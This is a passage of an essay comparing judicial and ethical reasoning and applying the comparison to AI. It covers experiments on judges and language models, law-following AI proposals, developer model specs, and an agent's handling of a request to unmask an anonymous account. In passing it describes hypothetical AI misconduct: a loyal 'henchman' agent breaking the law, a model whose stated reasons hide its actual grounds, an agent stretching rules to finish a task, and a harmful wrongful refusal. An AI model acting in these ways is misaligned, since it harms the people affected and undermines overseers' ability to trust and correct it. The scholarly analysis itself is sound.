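Law does apply it on a much larger scale and with less consent. A smoker can rent another house, but Ben cannot easily choose another legislature. Legal decisions also come from people who opposed one another, and Waldron points out that a statute stays in force after those who passed it have lost office. An ethical agent sometimes has to defer to a particular person with a particular right, while a judge routinely has to defer to a great many people, including some whose whole outlook she rejects.

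Anyone who thinks this deference separates law from ethics still faces a dilemma. If there is a good moral reason to give weight to the legislature's mistake, an ethical agent who reasoned well would give it the same weight. If there isn't, the judge has no moral reason to give it any. This is especially clear on the one-system view, which holds that the weight of a statute just is the moral difference its enactment made. A person who denied that a fair vote ever matters in itself would be making a moral mistake, not using a different, freer method.

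The dilemma shows that an ideal moral reasoner and an ideal judge might accept all the same values but still reason differently, and Raz's idea of exclusionary reasons explains why. A free agent may weigh the vote against everything else each night, as Ben did with his dinner, while someone who treats the vote as settling the matter does not reconsider whenever 50 seems better on balance. This policy makes sense for people who disagree about how fast is safe and tend to overrate their own hurry, since the vote was meant to keep them from acting on such calculations. A free agent could also adopt it, and would then reason about speed limits much as a judge does.

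Nobody can follow the speed limit of 35 without exception. Ana should not leave her neighbour bleeding in order to obey it. The legislature foresaw cases like hers and wrote an exception for "just cause" into the statute. If it had not, the judge would have to decide whether the limit was meant to rule out a reason like Ana's, which would require asking how much the neighbour's life mattered.

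## What experiments on judges and language models show

Theories of legal judgment describe how statutes and precedents ought to affect a judge's decision. Researchers can test whether the law has this effect by giving different judges the same facts with different law and comparing their decisions. If the law makes no difference, judges who cite it may only be putting into legal terms what they would have decided anyway.

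### One war-crimes appeal with two defendants

The best-known test of this kind used a fictitious appeal that closely resembled a real one at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave it to 32 American federal judges, who spent just under an hour on it. The defendant was a general whose army had supplied ammunition, fuel and officers' pay to an armed group in Bosnia, although he knew the group was attacking civilians. A trial court had convicted him of aiding the group's crimes and sentenced him to 27 years in prison. Both sides agreed that his military support was general and not aimed at any particular crime. The appeal therefore depended only on whether aiding a crime legally requires help "specifically directed" at it. If it does, the judges had to free him.

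The experimenters varied the precedent and the defendant, as the study's *Online Appendix* shows. Some judges read about a recent decision, *Šainović*, in which the tribunal's appeals judges held that the law did not require specific direction. Others read about *Vasiljević*, in which the same court described aiding as specifically directed help. In one version the defendant was a Serb general, Vuković, who later chaired a party called United Serbia and advised his government on Serb victims of Albanian persecution. In the other he was a Croat general, Horvat, who later helped to lead a reconciliation commission and whose lawyers expressed his deep regret at the bloodshed. The two men had done nearly the same things during the war.

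In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, judges upheld one defendant's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's, while the precedent had no detectable effect. If the defendant made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

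Meyer could only guess that the majority in *Riggs* chose its principles to justify a result it already wanted. In this experiment, random assignment gives much better evidence that something absent from the opinions influenced the decisions. The judges may not have been lying, because each saw only one defendant and could not have noticed that the other defendant might have fared differently.

The experiment is weaker evidence that precedent doesn't matter. If 16 judges saw each precedent, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups could be as much as 35 percentage points either way. A precedent that changed a quarter of the decisions could easily have gone undetected.

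A judge could also easily resist either precedent. If a precedent lays down a rule, as Alexander thinks, *Šainović* settled the appeal unless the court overruled it. But the defence pointed out that the accused in *Šainović* had been at the scene and had helped members of his own army, while this general was far away and helped a separate army. On Horty's reason model, those facts could be new factors for the defence, in which case *Šainović* would not settle the appeal. Prosecutors could answer that the court in *Vasiljević* was not trying to define aiding systematically. So a judge who declined to follow either precedent may have stayed within the law.

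Even when the law leaves a case open, a judge has no good reason to treat a Serb and a Croat differently. A general's regret might bear on his sentence, but neither his nationality nor his later career affects what counts as aiding a crime, or whether he did wrong during the war. The difference in how judges treated the defendants is therefore poor evidence that judges follow their consciences instead of the law. It suggests an influence that someone making a careful, free ethical judgment would also want to exclude.

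### Larger samples and other cases

The sequel, *Judges in the Lab* (2021), largely overcomes the problem of a small sample. It gave 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States a version of the appeal and also asked them to choose a prison sentence. The experimenters randomly assigned each judge a precedent that went against the defendant, favoured him or strongly favoured him. They also varied how sympathetic he was and whether the materials suggested a short, medium or long sentence.

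The effect of precedent was barely detectable. The researchers estimated that it was smaller than the effects of the defendant's irrelevant attributes and the suggested sentence, and they could rule out a much larger effect. The documents that judges consulted and the reasons they wrote differed between countries, but the differences did not follow the divide between common law and civil law. Lawyers often say that precedent matters more in common-law countries such as India and the United States than in civil-law countries such as France.

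This is the strongest evidence in the series against the view that precedent controls results. But it concerns horizontal precedent, an earlier decision of the same court, which a court can often depart from. It does not bear on Perry's claim that a judge may not in effect overrule a higher court. A laboratory also removes most of the pressures of judicial office, since no appeal follows and no colleague reads the opinion. Fish and Kennedy both thought that judges are constrained largely by the reactions of other lawyers, so judges may feel freer in an experiment than in court.

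In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) found a different pattern when 61 federal judges spent 50 minutes on a car accident case. They varied which outcome the law favoured, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. A rule ties the answer to a definite fact, such as where an accident happened, while a standard requires the judge to weigh several considerations. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced decisions or that rules constrained judges more than standards did, and no evidence that sympathy had an effect. Perhaps a car accident arouses less feeling than a war crime, or perhaps 61 judges were too few to show a modest effect.

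Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, tested sympathy more directly with hypothetical cases. They note that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about litigants, whereas an American court in 1897 called tears "legitimate arguments before a jury." Their results suggested that such feelings influence judges' rulings too, which is consistent with the war-crimes experiments but not with the car-accident experiment.

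Judges did better in *Ideology or Situation Sense?* (Kahan, Evans and colleagues, 2016), which tested whether judges and members of the public interpret the law in whatever way suits their political or cultural group. The results best supported the idea that legal training and experience help people resist this tendency, but only when they are reasoning about law.

This finding is compatible with the war-crimes results because the two experiments tested for different failures. Kahan and colleagues tested whether people with different values give different answers to the same legal problem, while Spamann and Klöhn tested whether judges as a group treat different defendants differently. Judges of every political outlook might agree on how to read a statute and still all be a little more lenient toward the general who expressed regret.

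In *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, Cohen (2025) examined about 640,000 decisions of American federal appeals courts from 1985 to 2020. A panel's political composition was associated with outcomes in types of case that make up about 90 percent of the total. Judges nominated by Democratic presidents tended to side with the litigant who seemed weaker. When neither litigant seemed weaker, they were more willing to reverse the lower court.

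The judge who is reluctant to evict a widow fits this pattern. But an association can appear in 90 percent of cases and still be small in each. Parties also tend to settle, or never sue, when the law makes the result obvious. A study of court decisions therefore misses many of the cases in which law constrains people most, and probably makes judges look freer than they are. It also cannot easily separate a judge's politics from a sincere theory of interpretation that leads to the same results.

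### The same appeal before a language model

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war-crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but the sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not, which was the opposite of what happened with the judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared 91 students at elite American law schools with 31 federal judges and found that the students, like GPT-4o, followed the law and ignored sympathy, while the judges did the reverse.

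Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in other prompts told it to take sympathy into account. Its answers sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. This bears on the test of admitted reasons, because GPT-4o excluded sympathy even when instructed to consider it.

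Sensitivity to precedent is harder to interpret, because the model may have treated the precedent as binding or only as good evidence of the right answer. In this experiment, changing the precedent also changed the briefs, so that one side could quote a recent ruling in its favour and the other had to explain it away. A model that simply favoured the better-supported brief would produce the same results as one that treated the precedent as binding. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would need a precedent whose reasoning the model rates as bad.

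The comparison with judges is also imperfect. Nancy Rapoport, who co-wrote a commentary on the study with a federal judge, says the model received the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. The judges in the original experiment could open the full documents, which were too long to read in the time allowed. A precedent may stand out more in a short packet. GPT-4o's training data may also have included the real tribunal's decisions, or even the 2016 experiment.

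Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a car accident case in which the decider had to work out which of two states' laws applied. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, whether they were applying a rule or a standard. The human judges were inconsistent and occasionally made factual or legal mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School article on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

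*Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, but it concedes that a judge who departs from the obvious answer when applying a standard may be using discretion the standard allows. The perfect scores show that these models can apply settled doctrine to clear facts, but much less about cases like *McLoughlin*, in which Hercules had to choose between principles on moral grounds.

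Models may also be less consistent about what ordinary words mean. One federal appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy, treating the model as a typical reader of English. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes experiments by Carissa Chen, then a law and economics student, on whether popular models can fill that role. She argued that they are less stable and consistent than many people assume.

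### Whether the constrained answer is better

In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran suggest that if GPT-4o decides like a law student, it may lack something that judges acquire with experience, such as a sense of when following precedent would be unjust. Experienced judges are presumably better at judging than students are, and Posner asked in his lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Anthropic's Claude drafted the 2025 text as a summary of their paper, and they lightly edited it. The results could also be read as good news for machines, since GPT-4o ignored facts that should not have mattered.

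The argument assumes that where judges differ from students, experience has made the judges better. Judges may be better than students at running a trial or assessing a witness but no better at ignoring a defendant's nationality. The war-crimes case is an especially poor example of judicial wisdom, because the facts that seem to have swayed the judges had no bearing on guilt. A fairer test would vary something that matters morally but the law excludes, such as the hardship of a tenant who has no defence. If judges responded to that hardship and a model did not, people who disagree about mercy and the rule of law would still disagree about which had judged better.

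The experiments also do not show that following precedent leads to good results in general, since the results are only as good as the precedents. A model that follows *Šainović* will convict and a model that follows *Vasiljević* will acquit, and at least one of those precedents must be wrong about what aiding a crime requires.

Posner also warned that a model's stated reasons may not be the motives for its decision, since models learn from the "official story" in judicial opinions. Judges' opinions raise the same difficulty. In both cases, people learn more by changing one fact and seeing whether the decision changes than by reading the explanation. GPT-4o wrote that sympathy was irrelevant, and sympathy did not affect its decisions, so its explanation passes that test on this point. But it could have reached those decisions in some other way and still written the same sentence about sympathy.

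### Five models and one set of principles

Different models may interpret the same text differently, even if a precedent moves one model in a predictable direction. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested for such differences in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, using 56 principles adapted from the document that Anthropic used to train its Claude models. They took real conversations between people and a chatbot and asked five open models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama) whether the chatbot's reply complied with a given principle. The models answered yes or no without giving an explanation.

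For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed in 94 percent of conversations on a principle that replies must "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. If someone asks for a pancake recipe, for example, a reply that never mentions equality could count as a violation or as irrelevant to the principle. On a principle about respecting freedom of thought and religion, the models disagreed in only 21 percent of conversations.

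He and colleagues then gave the models twelve interpretive rules like those judges use for statutes. One was to stick to the ordinary meaning of the words, another to serve the principle's purpose, and another to treat any list as complete. They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the models answer yes, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 0 when all five models agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two. The table gives the average entropy over 5,000 conversations for the five principles that had caused the most disagreement.

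| Principle | No interpretive rule | Lowest with a rule | Highest with a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The most helpful interpretive rule cut disagreement by between a quarter and a third, which still left a good deal of it. The figure slightly overstates the benefit, because the rule was picked as the best of twelve after the results were known. No single rule worked best for every principle. Treating lists as complete helped most with equality and human control, and least with assumptions about the user. Someone must therefore choose a rule for each principle, and the choice matters because switching from reading a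 principle for its words to reading it for its purpose often reversed a model's verdict.

The five models differed most on the principle about equality, yet when He and colleagues varied the interpretive rules for a single Qwen model, that principle produced less variation than almost any other. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences between the models that instructions about interpretation do not change. Similarly, two judges with the same theory of interpretation can disagree because they bring different assumptions to the text.

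Rewriting the principles worked better. He and colleagues used one Qwen model under all twelve interpretive rules and trained a smaller model to reword principles so that the verdicts would agree. The average entropy for a principle against torture and slavery fell from 0.265 to 0.027. But the original principle required a reply to "discourage and oppose" these things, while the new version required only that it not "promote or condone" them. A reply that never mentions torture meets the new requirement but arguably not the original one. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions thought the meaning had largely survived, but a legislature would probably treat replacing a duty to oppose with a duty not to support as a change in the law.

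A cruder method, which used prompts without further training, turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement that every reply include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. This requirement is easy to check but has almost nothing to do with risks to humanity. Critics of law-like rules for AI could cite it as a warning that people can make a standard easier to check by replacing the moral question with a different one.

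These models are much weaker than current ones, and a yes-or-no answer gives a model no chance to reason about a hard case. Newer models might agree more, but agreement would not show that they had interpreted the principles correctly, particularly if their training data were similar.

### Asking for a moral verdict as well

The war-crimes experiments asked judges and language models for a legal verdict but not for their moral opinion of the general, so they provide little evidence about readiness to act against one's own moral view. A model that already thinks the general deserves prison, for example, can follow *Šainović* without going against that view.

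An experimenter could ask about the same facts in two separate sessions, so that the first answer does not influence the second. In one session, the experimenter would ask whether the general deserves punishment, and in the other, whether the law requires the court to convict him. Suppose a model answers that 80 of 100 such generals deserve punishment, but acquits 70 of the 100 under *Vasiljević*. At most 20 of those acquittals can match its moral answers, so at least 50 conflict with them.

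The experimenter would also need to show the model the precedent in the moral sessions. If the model still judges that 80 of the generals deserve punishment after reading *Vasiljević*, the precedent has changed its legal verdicts without changing its moral judgments. If the number falls to 30, the court's reasoning may have persuaded the model, as it might persuade a free ethical judge.

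## What remains of the contrast between law and ethics for AI

Whether a model's legal verdicts can differ from its moral ones matters most to people who want AI systems to follow the law first and anyone's ethics second. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for that order in detail. They consider AI agents that can do whatever a skilled person can do at a computer. An agent that was merely loyal to its user, which they call an "AI henchman," would break the law whenever the likely gain outweighed the risk to the user. They want agents to obey the law even when nobody would find out if they broke it, and they think the law should require this at least where agents exercise government power.

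### Why law before a company's values

Agents seem to need some limit beyond their users' wishes, because some users want to do harm. Developers often supply limits from values they have chosen themselves, and people who don't share those values object. In early 2024, for example, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and it refused to draw a white couple although it drew couples of other races. Critics took this as evidence that AI products carry the liberal politics of the companies' employees. *Law-Following AI* accepts that people of any politics have reason to worry when a small group picks the values. It argues that law is a better source, for five reasons:

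- *Legitimacy*: elected legislatures make law, and independent courts review it.
- *Agreed sources*: people largely agree that constitutions, statutes, regulations and court decisions are where to find the law, and ethics has no such list.
- *Clearer rules*: legal rules tend to be more definite than ethical maxims.
- *Easier assessment*: people can judge whether a legal argument is valid with less controversy than an ethical one.
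- *Settled disputes*: when people disagree about what the law means, courts can decide the matter with authority.

The article doesn't claim that law is enough, or that AI agents should do no moral reasoning of their own. It allows agents to take some legal risks and leaves open which laws they must follow, though it gives much more weight to the Constitution and laws against murder than to laws against jaywalking.

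### The five reasons in hard cases

The argument from legitimacy is strongest where a legislature has plainly decided something. If a statute requires "reasonable" care, an agent has to decide much of what that means for itself. Legislatures leave such questions to judges too, but judges hold public office and higher courts can correct them. So the more an agent relies on its own moral judgment, the less legitimacy it gets from the law. It still gets some, because the statute rules out certain answers, whereas no electorate voted for any part of a company's list of values.

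Agreement about sources holds up better as a contrast between law and ethics. The judges in *Riggs* disagreed about who should have the farm, but they were all reading the same statute. An AI agent's position is more complicated because it may work across borders. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) that the relevant law could be that of the place where the agent operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, or where the people it affects live. Someone also has to choose which areas of law the agent must obey. A developer who makes an agent strict about copyright and relaxed about labour law is making a value judgment, even though every rule the agent must follow is law.

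The claim about clarity is true of speed limits but much less true of negligence. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that standards of reasonableness appear throughout the law. They describe a study of how people decide whether failing to take a precaution was negligent. Human jurors and language models both gave much more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness, although most scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more. The models therefore seem able to imitate how people apply the word "negligent", but this doesn't show that either the models or the people apply it correctly. Clarity also comes largely from writing rules down in detail, which a company can do as well as a legislature.

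Legal arguments are easier to assess than other moral arguments, mainly because bad ones are easier to expose. Other lawyers can show that a reading contradicts the text or leaves several precedents unexplained. But when several readings pass those tests, as in *McLoughlin*, the argument about which is fairest is as hard to assess as any other moral argument.

In hard cases, law differs from ethics most clearly in having procedures for settling disputes. A court's ruling can end a dispute without convincing anyone that it is correct, and ethics has no institution with that power. Before the House of Lords ruled for Mrs McLoughlin, lawyers could reasonably disagree about her claim. Afterwards they could still think the decision wrong, but she had won. But an AI agent benefits from such procedures only if somebody brings the question to court, and some legal limits on governments are hardly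 ever litigated.

An agent could avoid some moral judgment by predicting how a court would rule. A prediction is a factual claim that people can check against later decisions. *Law-Following AI* finds this attractive, partly because an agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. It adds that the agent must not count its own chances of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. The war-crimes experiments suggest that the agent would also have to ignore bias in judges' decisions. If judges favour one general over another for reasons the law excludes, an accurate prediction will include that favouritism. An agent that leaves it out is judging what a court *should* decide, which requires its own view of which influences are proper.

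### Training a model as Dworkin's judge

Developers can borrow methods from legal theory even for rules that are not law. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares training a language model with Dworkin's account of judging. In pretraining, a model learns patterns from an enormous body of text, much as a judge absorbs past decisions, and Caputo treats this as the counterpart of Dworkin's "fit". The counterpart of "justification" is a later stage in which developers train the model on written principles. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model judges which replies comply best with a list of principles, and developers use those judgments to train the model that people will use.

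Caputo distinguishes Dworkin's fit from statistical fit. Dworkin's judge rejects a reading that matches the record if it states no principle of justice. Caputo thinks this is why *at the scene* already fails at the stage of fit in *McLoughlin*. A model in pretraining applies no such test to its text and tends to reproduce the most common view in that text, so Caputo calls these models "majoritarian machines." He suggests that developers could train one model to recognise racism, have it edit the training text, and train a new model on the result. But he suspects it may be better to let a model learn about evil first and correct it later.

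The comparison is inexact in other ways too. Judges respect past decisions because courts with authority made them, while a model's training text mixes court rulings with novels and arguments between strangers. Fit also constrains justification less in training than in court. Dworkin's judge mostly uses justification to choose among readings that already fit fairly well, but developers can train a model to refuse a request for an anthrax recipe even when, as Caputo says, the recipe is the most likely continuation of the text. A collection of past decisions about how to apply the written principles would be a closer counterpart to the legal record.

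Caputo's alternative would create one. He starts from an existing method called case-based reasoning, in which experts pick a feature that might matter, such as the age of someone using an internet service. A language model writes versions of a case that differ only in that feature, people decide each version, and a model learns from their decisions where they draw the line. Caputo objects that the experts have already decided which differences count. He would have members of the public choose principles such as fairness and then judge cases that a model generates from those principles.

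People who chose different principles may still agree about a case. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. Caputo would use such cases as fixed points for later decisions. He would also add higher principles for resolving conflicts, including protection for minorities, because otherwise the majority could decide everything by voting on cases.

This would make a model accountable to other people's past decisions, as a judge is. It would also have the main difficulty of precedent, which is that any two cases are alike in countless ways. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024), an earlier version of the idea based on Hart and Sunstein, identifies a further practical problem. A language model tends to write cases near the core of a word's meaning, but the people judging the cases would need examples from the edges.

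Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, applies legal interpretation to users' instructions. He thinks law can guide AI systems as well as penalise them. Suppose a user tells an assistant to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for what turns out to be the day of the Indianapolis 500 motor race. The best room left costs $1,000, and an equally good one in neighbouring Indianapolis costs far less. Lawyers have long had to work out what people meant by brief instructions, using default terms, commercial custom, canons of interpretation (standard rules for reading documents) and implied terms such as reasonableness. An assistant could use the same tools, together with the user's past bookings, to choose a room. This seems promising for hotels, where the main aim is to find out what one person wants. The tools settle less when the assistant must judge what is reasonable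 by weighing that person's wishes against someone else's interests.

### Law as a minimum

Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with the law as a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, necessary but not sufficient. The law doesn't cover much of private life, so an agent could break no law and still neglect its user's long-term health. But Kolt and colleagues also say that strict compliance can be harmful, as when someone needs to speed in a medical emergency, and that civil disobedience is sometimes right. This is hard to reconcile with a lower bound. If an ethical agent should sometimes break the law, compliance is closer to a strong presumption than a strict minimum, and the agent needs moral judgment to know when the presumption fails.

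The difficulty is clear when laws are unjust. In 1850, an agent that refused only illegal orders would have helped return people who had escaped slavery and refused to help hide them. Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak politically to change it. Letting agents choose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law and, in time, the rule of law.

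One proposed response is to align AI systems with international human rights, even where a country's own law violates them. That would give an agent a public standard for rejecting a wicked law. But human rights are among the most abstract parts of law, and the principle that most divided He and colleagues' five models concerned equality and fair treatment. An agent that relied on such rights to override a clear statute would replace a definite rule with one it had to interpret morally. This is worth doing when the statute permits slavery, but probably not for most tax laws.

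Kolt and colleagues also say that AI systems cannot yet do the reasoning that Dworkin's approach requires, though they expect this to change. They report no test of the claim, and it now looks too pessimistic. According to the workshop proceedings, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro later made no legal errors in Posner and Saran's car accident case, and stronger models now exist. A current model can list principles that might explain the cases before *McLoughlin*, check each against the record and argue that one is fairest.

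Exams and settled doctrine don't show whether the model's final moral choice would be good, but we have no agreed test of that for judges either. Judges are allowed to make the choice because a legal system has given them that power, and a model does not acquire it by reasoning well.

### What developers' documents leave to judgment

Developers face gaps in their own rules too. Kolt and colleagues observe that Anthropic's original constitution for Claude contained conflicting values and gave little guidance on resolving the conflicts, which the 2026 version tries to remedy. Under that version, Claude should fill gaps with the reading that makes the whole document most coherent, judged by the text, Anthropic's explanations and its views on particular cases, and the company's broader intentions.

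This is close to Dworkin's method, except that Claude's reading has to fit Anthropic's opinions about particular cases. Hercules could treat a legislator's belief about the snail darter's dam as a mistake in light of her wider convictions. The difference binds Claude more tightly to the document's author. It also means that Claude looks for coherence in one company's outlook, rather than in the decisions of people who opposed one another.

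In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The revision, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, made faithfulness to human intent the foundation and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, because capable models will meet situations that no instruction covers. In those situations, a model must serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. The boundaries work like a statute, but within them the model judges much as a good employee does, by asking what the person giving the instructions would want.

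Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which *THE Journal* described in September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task. A model that can't do a job within the rules must fail at it rather than work around them. The draft clearly meets the test of readiness to act against one's own view, since the model must stop even if it thinks finishing would do more good. But the model still has to distinguish interpreting a rule from working around it. Kennedy's imagined judge, searching for a lawful reason to refuse the injunction, could have described his search as either. Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train its models.

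All three companies can rewrite their documents when they dislike the results. A legislature can also amend a statute, but those who voted against the statute get another vote, and a judge cannot rewrite it. A model's faithful adherence to its developer's document shows that people can constrain its judgment, but not that the constraint is legitimate.

### How an agent's position differs from a judge's

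A judge usually hears from both sides after the event, whereas an AI agent usually acts first, on one person's account of the facts, and a court may never hear of it. If the agent has misread the law, somebody may lose money or go without medicine before anyone can object.

The law also demands different things of a judge and a law-following agent. A judge has to decide the case, so the law can require her to evict a widow whom she would rather let stay. A law-following agent mainly has to avoid breaking the law, and in most jobs it can lawfully decline a lawful task. If a landlord's agent thinks the eviction is wrong, it still must not alter the bank records to show that the widow has paid. But law-following does not require it to draft the eviction notice, though loyalty to the landlord might. Law-following therefore requires an agent to forgo illegal acts it thinks right far more often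 than to do things it thinks wrong, which makes the proposal easier to accept morally than a judge's duty. Refusing can also do harm, as in the workshop proceedings' example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly declines to fire on a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers relying on it.

An AI agent holds no office, and the people it affects may have no appeal. *Law-Following AI* describes a hypothetical prison where a warden takes revenge on a prisoner by having the staff withhold his medicine, damaging his sight. The prisoner could sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, but the statute applies only to a "person," so he might have nobody to sue if an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing. Some people at the workshop argued that agents with legal duties would need procedural rights, such as a right to appeal, but the prisoner's need for an appeal seems more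 urgent.

Copies of one model may also apply the same reading in millions of cases. The advantage is that like cases would be treated alike far more reliably than they are by hundreds of judges. But disagreement among judges shows that a question is hard and gives higher courts rival answers to compare. If every agent reads a statute for its words, or every agent reads it for its purpose, nobody sees how the other reading works in practice. Rules that officials seldom enforced could also suddenly apply everywhere, which legislators never expected. *Law-Following AI* warns that a single trial judge could change how every agent reads the law, and suggests panels of judges drawn at random from around the country.

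Defenders of law-following AI can reply that agents should refer doubtful cases to people. This is sensible where the stakes are high and there is time, but it is expensive. Suppose copies of an agent make a million decisions a day, and 1 percent are legally doubtful. If a lawyer needs twenty minutes for each doubtful case, the operator needs more than 400 lawyers working eight-hour days. Boeglin notes that assistants cannot always consult even their users in time.

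The agent must also recognise which cases are doubtful. The wording of the statute in *Riggs* was clear, and a literal-minded agent would have given Elmer the farm without asking anyone. It would have needed some moral sense to notice that something was wrong.

Another reply is that agents should record reasons that people can review. Kolt and colleagues warn that a model's visible reasoning often doesn't show why it produced an answer. But reviewers can test the reasons by changing one fact, as the war-crimes experiments did, and they can rerun a case with the same model a thousand times, which they can't do with a judge. These tests would catch a model that gave legal reasons for a choice it had made on other grounds, if reviewers thought to vary the right fact.

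The most cautious reply limits the duty to clear law. Agents would refuse plain fraud, theft and unconstitutional orders, but would not claim to be applying the law where its meaning is open. This preserves most of the appeal of the five reasons, because clear prohibitions have the best claim to legitimacy and are easiest to check. Open cases would then be decided by users' wishes, developers' values or the agent's own ethics, so people would still dispute whose values should govern them. The line between clear and open law also depends partly on how hard someone looks for an exception, as Kennedy argued, and an agent strongly motivated to finish its task would look hard for one.

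### Naming an anonymous critic

Kolt and colleagues describe an agent whose user tells it to use public information to find out who runs certain anonymous social media accounts. The agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) includes "respect privacy" but does not specify whether that covers public information. They think the agent should look at similar past cases and at the purpose of the privacy instruction.

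Suppose the company that wrote the instruction has published three earlier rulings by its staff. Under the first, the agent had to refuse to work out a stranger's home address from their holiday photographs. Under the second, it was free to tell a customer which registered company ran a shop's account. Under the third, it had to refuse to name an anonymous reviewer to a restaurant owner annoyed by the review.

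A café owner now asks for the name of a reviewer who mocked his cooking. The agent thinks the review was cruel and that the reviewer should answer for it. A free reasoner could act on that opinion, but a constrained reasoner has to refuse because the café's case doesn't differ in any important way from the restaurant's. The company's staff could check the refusal in a minute.

The next request is harder. A woman says that an anonymous account has been threatening her, and she wants to know who is behind it. The constrained reasoner considers three readings of the instruction:

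- *Secrets only*: privacy protects only information that is not already public.
- *No exposure*: the agent may not identify or locate private people who have not made themselves known.
- *No exposure without threats*: the same, except for people who use their anonymity to threaten whoever is asking.

*Secrets only* does not fit the rulings, because both refusals concerned public information. The other two readings fit all three. On Horty's model, the threats are a new factor that leaves the case open. To choose between the two readings, the constrained reasoner has to ask how much anonymity is worth and how much danger justifies ending it. A free reasoner would ask the same questions and might well give the same answers.

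The two may still act differently, because of who has the authority to decide. Suppose the free reasoner estimates that 95 of every 100 people who make such a request are honest, and that the rest are trying to find someone they mean to harm. It counts the benefit to each honest person as one and the harm from helping each liar as ten. Over 100 requests, the benefits come to 95 and the harms to 50, so it gives the woman the name. But if only 90 of the 100 are honest, the benefits come to 90 and the harms to 100. A person who made this mistaken estimate might expose one victim, but copies of the agent would repeat the mistake in every such conversation until someone noticed.

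The constrained reasoner may think *no exposure without threats* is the better reading and still not act on it. It cannot hear from the account's owner or take back a name once it has disclosed it, and the company's staff have made all the earlier rulings. So it refers the question to them, records both readings and why it prefers one, and meanwhile helps the woman save the messages and report them to the police. If she is in immediate danger, the delay could seriously harm her.

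A careful free reasoner might also refer the case because it noticed how uncertain its estimate was. But it could abandon that policy whenever a particular woman seemed especially believable, and skilled liars would try to seem so. The constrained reasoner leaves the decision to the staff even then. If they approve the exception, they can publish a fourth ruling, which every copy of the agent will follow in later cases.

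In this example, legal method makes the agent's judgment more predictable and easier to correct, but it does not make the instruction democratic, because the company wrote both the instruction and the rulings. If a privacy statute clearly prohibited such searches, a law-following agent would have to refuse the woman's request even after the staff had approved it.
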